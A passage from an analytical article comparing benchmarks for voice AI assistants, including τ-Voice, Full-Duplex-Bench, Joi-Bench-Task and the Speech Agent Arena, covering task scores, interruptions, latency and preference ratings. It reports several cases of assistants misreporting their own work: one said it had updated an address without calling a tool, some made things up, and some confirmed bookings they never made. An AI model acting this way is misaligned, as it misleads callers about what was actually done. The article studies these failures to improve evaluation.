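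τ-Voice, the source of some of the latency figures above, is the best one to study in detail because its code, its caller's instructions and an analysis of its failures are all public.

### One call in τ-Voice

τ-Voice comes from Sierra, an American company that builds customer-service assistants. Sierra already had a text benchmark, τ²-bench, in which the customer types. Ray and colleagues kept its tasks, tools, company policies and databases, and replaced the typing with speech. Of the 278 tasks, 114 concern a shop, 114 a phone company and 50 an airline.

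Each task specifies how the company's records should look at the end. The assistant passes if the records match and it has told the caller anything the task requires. In one call, the assistant said it had updated a shipping address but had not called any tool, so it failed, however smooth the conversation was. The score, pass@1, is the share of tasks that the assistant passes on a single attempt.

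In one of the shop tasks, the caller is Mei Patel, who has forgotten her email address. She wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and to check whether she mistyped her address. The table shows five moments from a call with Google's Gemini Live as the assistant.

| Time | What happened | How the test scored it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | The assistant said "Hello!" while the caller was still explaining | Interruption by the assistant |
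| 68 s | The caller cut in with "Jigsaw first", and the assistant stopped but then said nothing for about five seconds | Failure to respond |
| 82 s | The caller said "Give me a moment", and the assistant stopped and replied "Sure, take your time" | Wrong response to speech meant for someone else |
| 113 s | The caller said "Yeah, that's it", and the assistant talked on | Failure to stop |
| 121 s | The caller said "mm-hmm", and the assistant talked on | Correct |

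The score at 82 seconds is debatable. τ-Voice treats "Give me a moment", along with "Hold on a second" and "I'm on the phone", as speech to another person, but a human receptionist would probably also have said "Sure, take your time".

The language model GPT-4.1 writes each of the simulated caller's lines, with the hesitations and restarts of ordinary speech, from the task's instructions and the conversation so far. A speech synthesiser reads the line in one of seven voices. The system then adds background noise, muffles some lines, drops fragments to imitate a poor connection and reduces the sound to telephone quality. The conversation advances in 200-millisecond steps, and the caller and the assistant can both speak during the same step.

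Fixed thresholds and two extra prompts determine when the caller speaks. The caller waits for a second of silence before replying. While the assistant is talking, a language model checks every two seconds whether the caller has heard enough to interrupt, and another check determines whether the caller says "mm-hmm". If the assistant interrupts, the caller keeps talking for one second and then stops.

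The caller's software can take about 1.5 seconds to produce a line, but τ-Voice doesn't count the wait because it measures time by the audio exchanged. This works because the providers' systems also measure time by the amount of audio they have received. An evaluator can therefore use a slow but capable language model as the caller, and can repeat a call with the same noises at the same moments, although the wording will still vary.

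Stopping the clock doesn't work for every assistant. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that extends τ-Voice's caller, found that GPT-Live needs a continuous stream of audio in real time, so the caller's software has to keep pace with the call.

### Clean and realistic calls

Ray and colleagues ran every task under two conditions, both with telephone sound quality. Clean calls use two American voices, with no noise or interruptions from the caller. Realistic calls use five other voices, four of them with strong non-American accents, over street noise or a television. About once a minute a dog barks or a siren passes. The connection loses around 2% of the sound, and one line in five is muffled. The caller also interrupts, coughs, says "mm-hmm" and talks to other people.

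For realistic calls, the test reports four measures of the conversation:

- Responsiveness is the average of two shares: the caller's turns that the assistant answers, and the caller's interruptions for which it stops within two seconds.
- Latency is the average of response latency and stop latency.
- Interrupt rate is how often the assistant starts speaking before the caller has finished, as a percentage of the caller's turns. It can exceed 100% if the assistant interrupts some turns more than once.
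- Selectivity is the average share of backchannels, coughs and remarks to others that the assistant rightly ignores. The assistant fails if it stops within one second of such a sound, or, when it was silent, starts talking within two.

Responsiveness averages the share of user turns an assistant answers and the share of interruptions it stops for, so the score alone doesn't show how many turns went unanswered. Ray and colleagues wrote, based on Google's 69%, that its model failed to respond to nearly a third of user turns, but an assistant that answered 90% of turns and stopped for 48% of interruptions would get the same score.

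### Voice against text

The table gives the share of tasks completed. Each voice entry shows the clean result first and the realistic result after the arrow. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 reasons before it answers.

| Domain | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google, voice | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 81% | 76% | 45% → 30% | 71% → 45% | 48% → 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28% → 30% | 48% → 40% | 46% → 36% |
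| Phone company | 90% | 34% | 20% → 18% | 28% → 21% | 58% → 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 31% → 26% | 49% → 35% | 51% → 38% |

The voice models completed 31 to 51% of tasks on clean calls and 26 to 38% on realistic ones, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. Most of the gap was already present on clean calls, which had no noise or interruptions. The voice models scored 34 to 54 points lower than GPT-5 on those calls, and realistic conditions lowered their scores by another 5 to 14 points.

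Much of that first loss has little to do with speech. GPT-4.1, working in text and without reasoning first, completed 54% of the tasks, three points more than the best voice model on clean calls. In the phone company's tasks it completed only 34%, well below xAI's voice model. The comparison with GPT-5 therefore combines the effect of speech with the effect of not reasoning before answering. Both matter to a company choosing between a chat window and a phone line, but the comparison with GPT-4.1 is better for judging how well a model handles speech.

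The averages also don't show that the models ranked differently from one domain to another. OpenAI's model was by far the best at the shop's tasks, but xAI's completed twice as many of the phone company's tasks as OpenAI's did on clean calls. Google's model scored two points higher on realistic airline calls than on clean ones, but that is a difference of one task out of 50, and gaps that small mean little.

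On realistic calls, no provider did well on every measure.

| Provider | Tasks completed | Responsiveness | Interrupt rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26% | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 38% | 83% | 84% | 57% |

Ray and colleagues describe Google's interrupt rate as the lowest, but their table gives a lower rate for OpenAI, 14%. OpenAI's model always reacted, including to nearly everything it should have ignored. xAI's model ignored stray sounds more often than the others but interrupted 84 times per 100 turns, and it still completed the most tasks. The simulated caller has a perfect memory and picks up where it left off, whereas a person interrupted that often might lose track and not finish the call.

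### What noise, accents and overlap each cost

Ray and colleagues added the parts of the realistic condition to clean calls one at a time, using only the shop tasks, to see which one hurt performance.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise and a poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
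| With interruptions, backchannels, coughs and side remarks | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, by about 10 points, but almost all of that drop came from OpenAI and xAI. xAI's model lost 18 points, over a third of its score, while Google's lost one point. This difference is not visible in the average, but it matters to a company whose customers have many accents.

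The loss on accented voices may not come from accent alone, because the voices differ in other ways too. The instructions to the speech synthesiser make one speaker slow, distracted and far from the microphone, and another hurried and annoyed. The five voices are also synthetic, and Ray and colleagues call the finding indicative rather than definitive. Recordings of real people with the same accents reading the same lines would show how much of the loss comes from the accent itself.

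Overlap and stray sounds lowered scores by about 7 points on average. Google's score fell by 11 points and OpenAI's by 14, while xAI's rose by 4. Interruptions are unlikely to have caused the gain, and with 114 tasks a four-point difference is well within chance. Ray and colleagues ran the shop tasks twice, and the best clean score fell from 71% to 68% when they pooled the runs. The overall drops from text to clean calls and from clean to realistic calls were statistically significant for all three providers.

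### Why calls failed

Two annotators listened to 91 failed calls and marked the first critical error in each to identify the cause. In 43 of them, the text models had completed the task, but most voice models failed it even on clean calls. In the other 48, most voice models completed the task on clean calls but failed it on realistic ones. The annotators initially agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion.

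| First critical error | Failed even on clean calls | Failed only on realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Assistant misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Assistant made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Assistant ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Assistant failed to respond | 1 | 4 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |

Wrong reasoning and mishearing accounted for 55 of the 91 failures, and only five were failures to respond. The most common obstacle was the identity check at the start of the call. Assistants got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and they could do nothing else without the customer's record.

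Collecting a single value accurately is a different skill from conversation, and τ-Entity, which Artificial Analysis includes in its methodology, tests it separately. The assistant phones a customer to get one missing value, such as a medication, a code or a surname. Each of the 200 tasks runs in three audio conditions, and the assistant must get the value right in all three to pass. An assistant that succeeded 80% of the time in each condition, independently, would score about 51%.

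The annotators' table probably understates the effect of timing. It has no row for interruptions and records only the first critical error, so if an assistant interrupted a caller partway through an email address and then searched for the incomplete address, the failure would probably count as mishearing or wrong reasoning. According to QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), the announcement of a talk on τ-Voice, small distortions in the conversation cascade into tool-calling errors.

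The experiment that added one condition at a time gives a second estimate, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of causes. In the shop tasks, the three voice models averaged 38% on realistic calls, 43 points below GPT-5 in text. Overlap and stray sounds accounted for about 7 of those points, or a sixth. The effects don't add up exactly, but both estimates suggest that bad timing explains only part of the gap between text and voice. Neither includes the effect of slow replies, because the simulated caller waits patiently.

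### How far the gap has closed

The gap has narrowed quickly since March. Ray and colleagues report that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025, for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, to 67% in April 2026, for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. They credit most of the improvement to reasoning, which the new Grok model could do and its predecessor couldn't. The best text models still scored about 85%.

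Artificial Analysis runs τ-Voice itself and now lists much higher scores.

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high | 82.8% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 75.0% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low | 59.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | 45.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% |
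| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% |

These scores can be compared with the March results only if they come from the same version of the test. Version 2.0 has 50 tasks in each domain, a newer language model as the caller and only two voices, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores are not comparable with those of version 1.0. The leaderboard's charts are labelled 2.0, but the listed scores are probably from version 1.0. In June, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-Realtime-2 at its high setting an overall score of 77.2%, an equal average of three tests, including τ-Voice. The three scores that the leaderboard lists today, 96.6%, 95.3% and 39.8%, still average 77.2%.

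The scores are also close to the original ones. GPT-Realtime-1.5 gets 38.8%, compared with 35% on realistic calls in March, and a December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 gets 22.8%, compared with 26%. If the scale is the same, the gap between the best voice model and GPT-5's 85% in text has shrunk from 47 points to about two. Stronger text models have appeared since that 85% score, so voice may still trail today's best text models by more than two points.

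The current scores also support the idea that reasoning caused much of the gap. GPT-Live-1 scores 74.5% when it delegates to GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 59.3% when it delegates to Sol at low effort, with the same voice model talking in both cases. Gemini 3.8 Live scores 30.1% and its Extended Thinking version scores 68.6%, even though the Extended Thinking version does slightly worse on Artificial Analysis's tests of pauses and interruptions (91.9% against 96.1%).

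Scores also vary with who runs the test. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 completed 52.1% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's run, about 15 points below the 67% that Ray and colleagues report. For GPT-Live-1, He and colleagues quote 84.7% on English tasks from Sierra's leaderboard at the end of October, ten points above the figure in the table. Different versions or settings may explain these gaps, but a buyer should compare models only within one organisation's results.

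OpenAI announced in September that GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra ranked first on "Tau3", meaning τ³-Bench, Sierra's wider suite that includes τ-Voice. Three models are now ahead of OpenAI's system on Artificial Analysis's full leaderboard: Phonic 1.1, Phonic 1 and Gemini 4 Live.

### A live examiner

τ-Voice can grade a call automatically because each task has one correct final state. Many conversations don't, and *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* covers some of these with an examiner that is itself a speech-to-speech model, GPT-Realtime. The examiner talks to the assistant in real time and works through a scenario in stages. As a diner, for instance, it asks for a table tonight or tomorrow, gives the size of the party and requests a window seat, leaves a name and number, and asks for confirmation. If the assistant hasn't met the goal of a stage, the examiner rephrases the request and doesn't move on.

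The examiner runs at two speeds. At the fast speed, it interrupts as soon as it has what it needs and gives backchannels. At the slow speed, it speaks only when the assistant has finished or paused for too long. Gemini, a language model, then rates the conversation from 1 to 5. The table shows ratings for handling corrections, such as a change from cold coffee to hot, and for keeping track of references such as "the quieter one".

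| System | Corrections, fast | Corrections, slow | References, fast | References, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.02 | 3.94 | 4.51 | 4.12 |
| Moshi | 2.88 | 3.46 | 2.76 | 3.84 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.74 | 3.50 | 2.62 | 2.86 |

GPT-Realtime leads Moshi by 1.75 points on references when the examiner is fast and by 0.28 when it is slow. An evaluator who tested at only one speed could call the difference large or negligible, depending on the speed. Turn-taking ratings also declined steadily as the conversations went on, which would not show up in a test of one or two exchanges.

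GPT-Realtime may have had an advantage because it was both the examiner and one of the three systems tested. The ratings are also fairly rough. On 120 conversations that people also rated, the judge's turn-taking scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.61, so they account for a little over a third of the variation in those ratings. One likely reason is that the judge works from a transcript, which conveys little of how a handover between speakers sounds, even with timestamps.

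Ray and colleagues also object that an evaluator can't set exactly when a live examiner interrupts, so two assistants may face interruptions at different moments. Stopping the clock gives the evaluator that control, but a live examiner can test assistants that don't allow the clock to be stopped, such as GPT-Live.

### Hesitant speech with no second chance

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of hesitant speakers, not a simulated caller. The *FDB v3 demo* page lists how often each system picked the right tools, filled in the right details and got everything right.

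| System | Right tools | Right details | Pass@1 | Interrupted the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 87.6% | 68.0% | 60% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 81.7% | 58.8% | 54% | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 78.6% | 59.3% | 49% | 14.1% |
| Cascaded system | 80.3% | 56.2% | 45% | 33.0% |
| Grok | 79.7% | 54.2% | 43% | 25.5% |
| Ultravox | 79.4% | 51.3% | 41% | 47.9% |

All six systems were much better at choosing a tool than at filling in details such as a date or destination, which people tend to correct halfway through a request.

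In v3, systems that interrupted less also tended to complete more tasks, the reverse of xAI's result in τ-Voice. Better models may simply do better on both measures, and six systems is a small sample. But the tests also handle early interruptions differently. If an assistant in v3 acts before the user changes Rome to Milan, the recording can't respond to the mistake, whereas the simulated caller in τ-Voice can notice and object. Tests with recordings probably overstate the harm of interrupting too early, while tests with a patient simulated caller probably understate it.

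### Changes of mind and interrupted answers

People also interrupt to change what they asked for. According to He and colleagues, *EchoChain* (2026) uses a caller that adapts to the conversation and interrupts at controlled moments to test whether an assistant revises its reasoning. It does not test whether the assistant completes a task with tools.

Joi-Bench-Task covers both. Its caller tracks the state of the call and acts at a chosen moment, such as 10 seconds into a database search or just after the assistant has read out a particular result. The tools take 5 to 60 seconds in most scenarios, so the assistant has a real wait to fill, unlike in τ-Voice. He et al. ran 140 cases on each of five commercial assistants, using clean audio.

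In one group of cases, the caller made five requests and added a sixth while the tools were running. The assistants reported the sixth result in 75 to 100% of calls but delivered all six results in only 50 to 75%. In another group, the caller withdrew a request. GPT-Live-1 still read out the unwanted result in 60% of calls, compared with 5 to 15% for the other four assistants. This fits the separation between speech and background work described earlier, in which a task may continue even after the cancellation reaches the voice model.

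Each of these conditions has only 20 cases, so a score of 75% is compatible with a true rate from 53% to 89%. The headline finding is that no assistant delivered all the required results in more than 55% of cases after a change. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the 55% score, but it scored 75 to 80% on each kind of change separately. The 55% figure probably counts a scenario as a success only if the assistant handled all three versions of it.

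He and colleagues also interrupted assistants as they read out a list of five items. The caller either asked for a pause or asked a question, and the assistant was then supposed to finish the list.

| System | Stop latency | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items never delivered, pause | Items never delivered, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 2.53 s | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
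| Gemini 3.8 Live | 2.38 s | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1.69 s | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1.15 s | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.07 s | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |

GPT-Realtime-2 stopped speaking the fastest but almost never resumed the list, so callers missed about four of the five items. GPT-Live-1 was the slowest to stop, but its callers missed almost nothing. An evaluator who measured only stop latency would have ranked GPT-Realtime-2 above GPT-Live-1, even though GPT-Live-1 was better for callers who wanted to hear the rest of the list.

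Assistants lose track partly because the system doesn't record how much the user has heard. A server can send audio faster than the user's device plays it, and interrupted audio may never play at all. If the system assumes that the user heard everything it sent, it will skip items that the user missed. Gemini 3.8 Live resumed after 90% of pauses but still left out 43% of the items, so evaluators need to compare what the assistant said before and after the interruption with the full list, not just check that it resumed.

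### How faithful simulated callers are

If a simulated caller doesn't follow its instructions, the assistant may fail a test it was never properly given. He et al. found that their caller delivered the intended interruption or change at the right time in 699 of 700 calls and answered all 92 clarifying questions that assistants asked.

τ-Voice's caller was less reliable. It made the first critical error in 14 of the 91 failures that the annotators examined: 21% of those on clean calls and 10% of those on realistic ones. If these shares held for all failures, and the assistant would have completed every one of those tasks with a better caller, xAI's score could rise from 51% to at most 61% on clean calls and from 38% to 44% on realistic ones. The gap to GPT-5 would still be large, but this is more than enough to change the order of the three providers.

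Version 2.0 deals with the problem by discarding any call in which the caller contradicts its instructions and rerunning it up to three times. That is reasonable, but it could inflate some assistants' scores. If a confusing assistant is more likely to cause the caller to make such mistakes, the discarded calls will include some of its worst. Evaluators who discard calls should publish how many they discarded for each system.

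Following instructions is not the same as behaving like a person. τ-Voice's caller differs from a human one in several ways that affect timing:

- It waits for a full second of silence before replying, about five times the typical gap between people. An assistant that pauses for 0.8 seconds in the middle of an answer will never lose the turn to this caller, but might to a person.
- It considers interrupting only every two seconds, so an objection can come well after the words that provoked it.
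- It says "mm-hmm" sparingly, with instructions to stay silent when in doubt. In the telephone conversations that Levinson and Torreira reviewed, most overlaps contained a backchannel or a short word of agreement.
- It reads the assistant's transcript and doesn't listen to its voice, so a mumbled or oddly stressed answer causes no misunderstanding. The annotators found the assistant's speech intelligible in all 91 calls, which makes this a small problem for now.
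- It puts up with delay. Its instructions tell it to ask whether the assistant is still there, and to end the call in frustration only if two such questions get no answer. A reply that takes four seconds every time costs the assistant nothing.

Nearly all of these make the test easier for an assistant with poor timing, so τ-Voice's task scores are better evidence of how well an assistant reasons, hears and uses tools than of whether a person would have stayed on the line.

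The caller can also differ between systems. Artificial Analysis notes that version 2.0 tests GPT-Live-1 with a caller that generates its speech in real time. It also gives GPT-Live-1 extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to its background model. All other models get the standard caller and prompt. GPT-Live-1 needs a somewhat different caller because its interface is continuous, but the extra instructions could help it, and running it without them would show how much they help.

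The best check on a simulated caller would be to have people make the same calls and compare the results. Ray and colleagues list such human studies as future work. Until someone does one, the closest substitute is a test by Artificial Analysis in which people talk to the models and an automated check determines whether each model made the right final tool calls. Twenty-two models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard have both that score and a τ-Voice score. The two rankings agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.49 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

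Gemini 3.8 Live completed 30.1% of τ-Voice's simulated tasks but 94.6% of the tasks with people, where only Grok Voice 3.0 did better. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The people had simple errands, such as ordering two pizzas or booking a dental check-up, while τ-Voice's callers often bring several problems that fall under complicated company rules. Most models also scored between 86 and 95% with people, so small differences could change their ranking. A low τ-Voice score is therefore a warning for a company with complicated calls, but a poor guide to which model will take a simple order correctly.

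## Testing with people in live conversations

Unlike τ-Voice's simulated caller, people are bothered by slow replies and notice when a voice is unpleasant. Calls with people cost more and vary from one to the next, but everything the caller experiences can influence the result.

When people know which assistant they are rating, their opinion of the brand can affect the score. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3. A blind comparison avoids both problems by having each person talk to two unidentified systems and say which was better.

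### One round of the Speech Agent Arena

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a public comparison of this kind, which opened in August. In 15 of its 35 scenarios the assistant has to use tools, for instance to order a takeaway. In the other 20 it only has to talk, for instance about a pool's Sunday opening hours. The participants are paid and screened. The company keeps the instructions for all but one scenario private so that developers can't tune their systems to them.

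Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* sets out the public scenario, a dental booking, in full. The participant plays a new patient, gives a member number and asks for Tuesday at 9:30. If that time is taken, the participant takes the earliest free morning, then has the assistant read the booking back. The participant makes the same call to both systems and must then pick one.

People who liked both calls equally still have to choose, which adds random votes and pulls the systems' scores closer together. Scale Labs, which runs its own blind voice comparison, allows ties and counts them as half a win. It also asks voters whether the loser misheard, gave an insufficient answer, or sounded worse. None of these options covers slow replies or interruptions, so voters have to report those in the comment box. The arena also asks diagnostic questions, and neither comparison counts the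 answers toward the score.

### From votes to ratings

Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each system a rating R and assumes that the chance of a participant preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. The fit finds the ratings that make all the votes together most probable, so it can compare two systems that were never paired, through the opponents they share. It also assumes that one number is enough to describe how much people prefer each system. If some people care most about speed and others about warmth, the rating depends on the mix of people who voted.

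The table gives some of the launch results, from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Preference (Elo) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 1,046 (1,016–1,076) | 74.6% (69.4–79.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 1,014 (985–1,043) | 71.8% (66.4–76.7) |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 (fixed) | 85.1% (80.8–88.6) |
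| ElevenLabs Agents (cascaded) | 937 (909–965) | 90.5% (86.7–93.4) |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | 917 (890–944) | 57.1% (51.1–62.9) |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, high | 908 (880–936) | 94.7% (91.5–96.8) |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | 892 (865–919) | 91.5% (87.7–94.3) |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 has no interval because the company fixes its score at 1,000 to set the scale. The other systems' intervals show the uncertainty in their distance from that score. Gemini, the best system at launch, had a modest lead of 46 points over GPT-Realtime-1.5, which was third. That lead means about 57% of people would prefer Gemini, with an interval of 52% to 61%.

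The leaderboard puts the minimal Gemini setting alone in first place, although its interval overlaps with that of the other Gemini setting. This can be correct because both ratings are distances from GPT-Realtime-1.5 and include the same uncertainty about it, which cancels out when the two settings are compared with each other. Lower ranks are much less certain. Grok's rating of 908 was the ninth highest of 21, but its rank could be anywhere from sixth to thirteenth.

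ElevenLabs Agents, a cascaded system, came fifth on preference and third on tasks. The announcement gives its text model as GPT-4o mini, while the leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other cascaded systems using these models completed far fewer tasks, with Deepgram at 73.7% using GPT-4o mini and Inworld at 69.9% using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whichever model ElevenLabs used, much of the difference probably comes from speech recognition and how each company connects the parts.

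### Calls that only sound successful

According to the ratings, about 69% of people would choose Gemini at its minimal setting over Grok, although Gemini failed 25.4% of its tasks and Grok failed 5.3%. Artificial Analysis explains that an assistant can sound as though it has carried out a request when the final tool call failed.

The spoken reply and the tool call are separate outputs. In the dental scenario, a model can look up the free times, say "You're booked for Tuesday at 9:30" and never call the tool that makes the booking. It can also call that tool with the wrong day. The read-back doesn't reveal either error because the assistant is repeating its own words. A real patient would find out on Tuesday, but participants have no real appointment and vote right after the calls. An evaluator could take a second vote after showing participants what each system had actually booked. The change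 between the two votes would show how much a pleasant voice matters to people who know the outcome.

Most of the scenarios involve no tools, so preference also reflects conversations that task success doesn't measure. Artificial Analysis calculates separate preference ratings for scenarios with and without tools, and the rating for those with tools is the fairer one to compare with task success.

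The company uses two language models to judge success. The first reads the transcript and checks whether the participant attempted the assigned task and gave the assistant a reasonable opportunity to act. The second reads the log of tool calls and checks that the assistant made every required final tool call with the right details and took no unwanted extra actions. It compares the details with the participant's final request, so participants can change their minds without the call being marked as a failure. Success is reported as a share of eligible calls. Grok had about 280 of these, judging by the width of its interval.

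The second judge doesn't count a misspelled name against the assistant if the participant never spelled it and the booking went through, whereas in τ-Voice names and email addresses were the most common obstacle. The first judge's exclusions matter more for timing. It excludes calls in which the participant abandons the task or hangs up before making the request, because these count as deviations from the scenario. The success rate could therefore leave out people who gave up because the assistant kept interrupting. Publishing the number of excluded calls for each system would show whether this happens often.

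### The standings since August

Newer systems have closed much of the gap between how much people like them and how well they complete tasks. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, released one of these systems, Grok Voice 3.0, on 14 October (Riley, 2026, SiliconANGLE). The figures below come from the current Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with time to first audio in seconds.

| System | Preference (Elo) | Tasks completed | Time to first audio |
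|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 1,078 | 74.1% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1,063 | 94.6% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 1,063 | 73.1% | 2.99 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1,062 | 94.8% | 0.81 |
| Phonic 1.1, high | 1,051 | 93.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low | 1,001 | 90.2% | 1.24 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | 87.9% | 0.81 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium | 984 | 88.3% | 1.34 |
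| Gemini 4 Live, high | 949 | 90.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 816 | 29.5% | 0.79 |

The system that led at launch still has the highest rating, but Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 are rated nearly as highly and complete about 95% of their tasks. A company choosing a system for bookings now gives up little by requiring both high ratings and reliable task completion.

Ratings from different dates aren't directly comparable. Apart from GPT-Realtime-1.5, fourteen systems appear in both the launch table and the current one, and all have gained points, typically about 50. The most likely reason is that GPT-Realtime-1.5 has done worse in later votes, which raises the ratings of systems measured against it. The August leader has risen from 1,046 to 1,078, so Grok Voice 3.0's 1,062 is above the leader's August rating but below its current one.

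Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus's rise from 699 to 844 is too large for that explanation. The model launched with 186 samples and a margin of 40 points either way. That margin covers only random variation in the votes, not the effects of an updated model, a different mix of opponents or new participants, so a rating based on few votes deserves more caution than its interval suggests.

Companies also have records of real calls. Riley reports that Grok Voice answers about 20,000 calls a day for Starlink, the satellite internet business, and that SpaceXSI says Grok Voice resolves roughly 70% of them without a human. Those callers have real problems, unlike the arena's participants. But they didn't try a second system for comparison, and the 70% may include people who gave up.

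### Speed and preference

Artificial Analysis found at launch that people generally preferred models with a shorter time to first audio, and suggested that responsiveness is part of why people prefer a conversation. Its examples were Gemini at its minimal setting (1,046 Elo, 0.96 seconds), GPT-Realtime-2 at its high setting (914 Elo, 1.14 seconds) and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus (699 Elo, 1.54 seconds).

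The trend is weak on the current leaderboard. The correlation across the 25 systems with both figures is −0.12. It is −0.42 without Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its high setting, which people like despite its 2.99-second response latency. Because one system changes the result this much, we can't draw a firm conclusion in either direction.

The Gemini result probably reflects how the company measures speed. It measures time to first audio on reasoning puzzles, not on the arena's calls, and Thinking Machines Lab found that the same model responded much faster to conversational clips. Arena participants asking about yoga classes may never have waited three seconds. The arena would be much more informative about speed if it published the response latency of its own calls.

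Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that speed causes preference, because the systems also differ in voice, wording and handling of pauses, among other things. In the calls Artificial Analysis reviewed, the well-liked models tended to answer quickly but also to sound more natural, with fewer stray noises. Alibaba's four Qwen models have ratings between 816 and 861. Three of them are slow, which fits the trend, but the fourth starts speaking after 0.79 seconds and has the lowest rating of all. Gemini 4 Live is the fastest system in the table but is rated well below three slower Gemini entries.

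The simplest way to separate the effects of speed and voice quality is to have each participant call the same assistant twice. In one call, chosen at random, the software delays every reply by an extra second. The model and voice are the same in both calls, so a consistent preference for the undelayed call must come from the delay. Maslych and colleagues did something similar with characters in virtual reality, though with waits of at least 1.5 seconds.

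In a second experiment, the evaluator slows the faster of two assistants until both take equally long to reply, so any remaining preference comes from the voice, the wording and other differences between them. Combining the two experiments, by testing each assistant at two speeds, also shows whether people mind a delay less when they like the voice.

If the caller starts talking again while the software is holding a reply to add delay, the software has to discard that reply, or the slower version will also interrupt more. Adding delay to a full-duplex model is harder. Delaying all its audio would make every "mm-hmm" late and the assistant slower to stop, and the model would react as though the caller had already heard words still waiting in the queue. A turn-based assistant is therefore a better starting point.

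Such an experiment needs about as many votes as the arena collected for each system at launch. If people prefer the faster version 55% of the time, equivalent to a 35-point Elo difference, around 780 votes give an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

### GPT-Live against its predecessor

OpenAI used a similar comparison, with longer conversations, when it launched GPT-Live in July 2026. People compared GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. The raters judged overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and naturalness. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that they preferred GPT-Live-1 over Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time and the mini version 69.2% of the time.

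Ten-minute conversations suit the question because they give the assistant many more chances to interrupt a pause or murmur "mhmm" at the wrong moment. The arena's published example calls last two or three minutes and follow a list of objectives, which leaves callers few occasions to stop and think. Asking about turn-taking separately from overall preference also helps, because the answers can show whether people liked the timing or just the voice.

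The 75.7% preference for GPT-Live-1 over Advanced Voice Mode is equivalent to a lead of almost 200 Elo points, which is very large. But OpenAI itself describes Advanced Voice Mode as rigid and prone to interrupting, and the same article notes that none of the published comparisons involves a rival. People could prefer GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode by this margin and still prefer Gemini to both.

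In the arena, GPT-Live-1 has a rating of 984 or 1,001, depending on its background model. That is level with GPT-Realtime-1.5, a turn-based OpenAI model, and about 60 to 80 points behind Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0. The two results are compatible, because Advanced Voice Mode isn't in the arena and short errands may not show what a full-duplex model does best. But a company that runs an appointment line shouldn't expect three-quarters of its callers to notice an improvement.

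Comparing a voice assistant with an older product also fails to separate the effects of each change. GPT-Live listens while it speaks, but OpenAI also gave it GPT-5.5 as a background model and remastered its nine voices, and any of these changes could win votes. Running GPT-Live with the old voices, or with the same background model behind both systems, would show how much of the preference comes from full-duplex conversation. According to The Batch, OpenAI didn't disclose latency at launch, so the effect of speed on the votes is also unknown.

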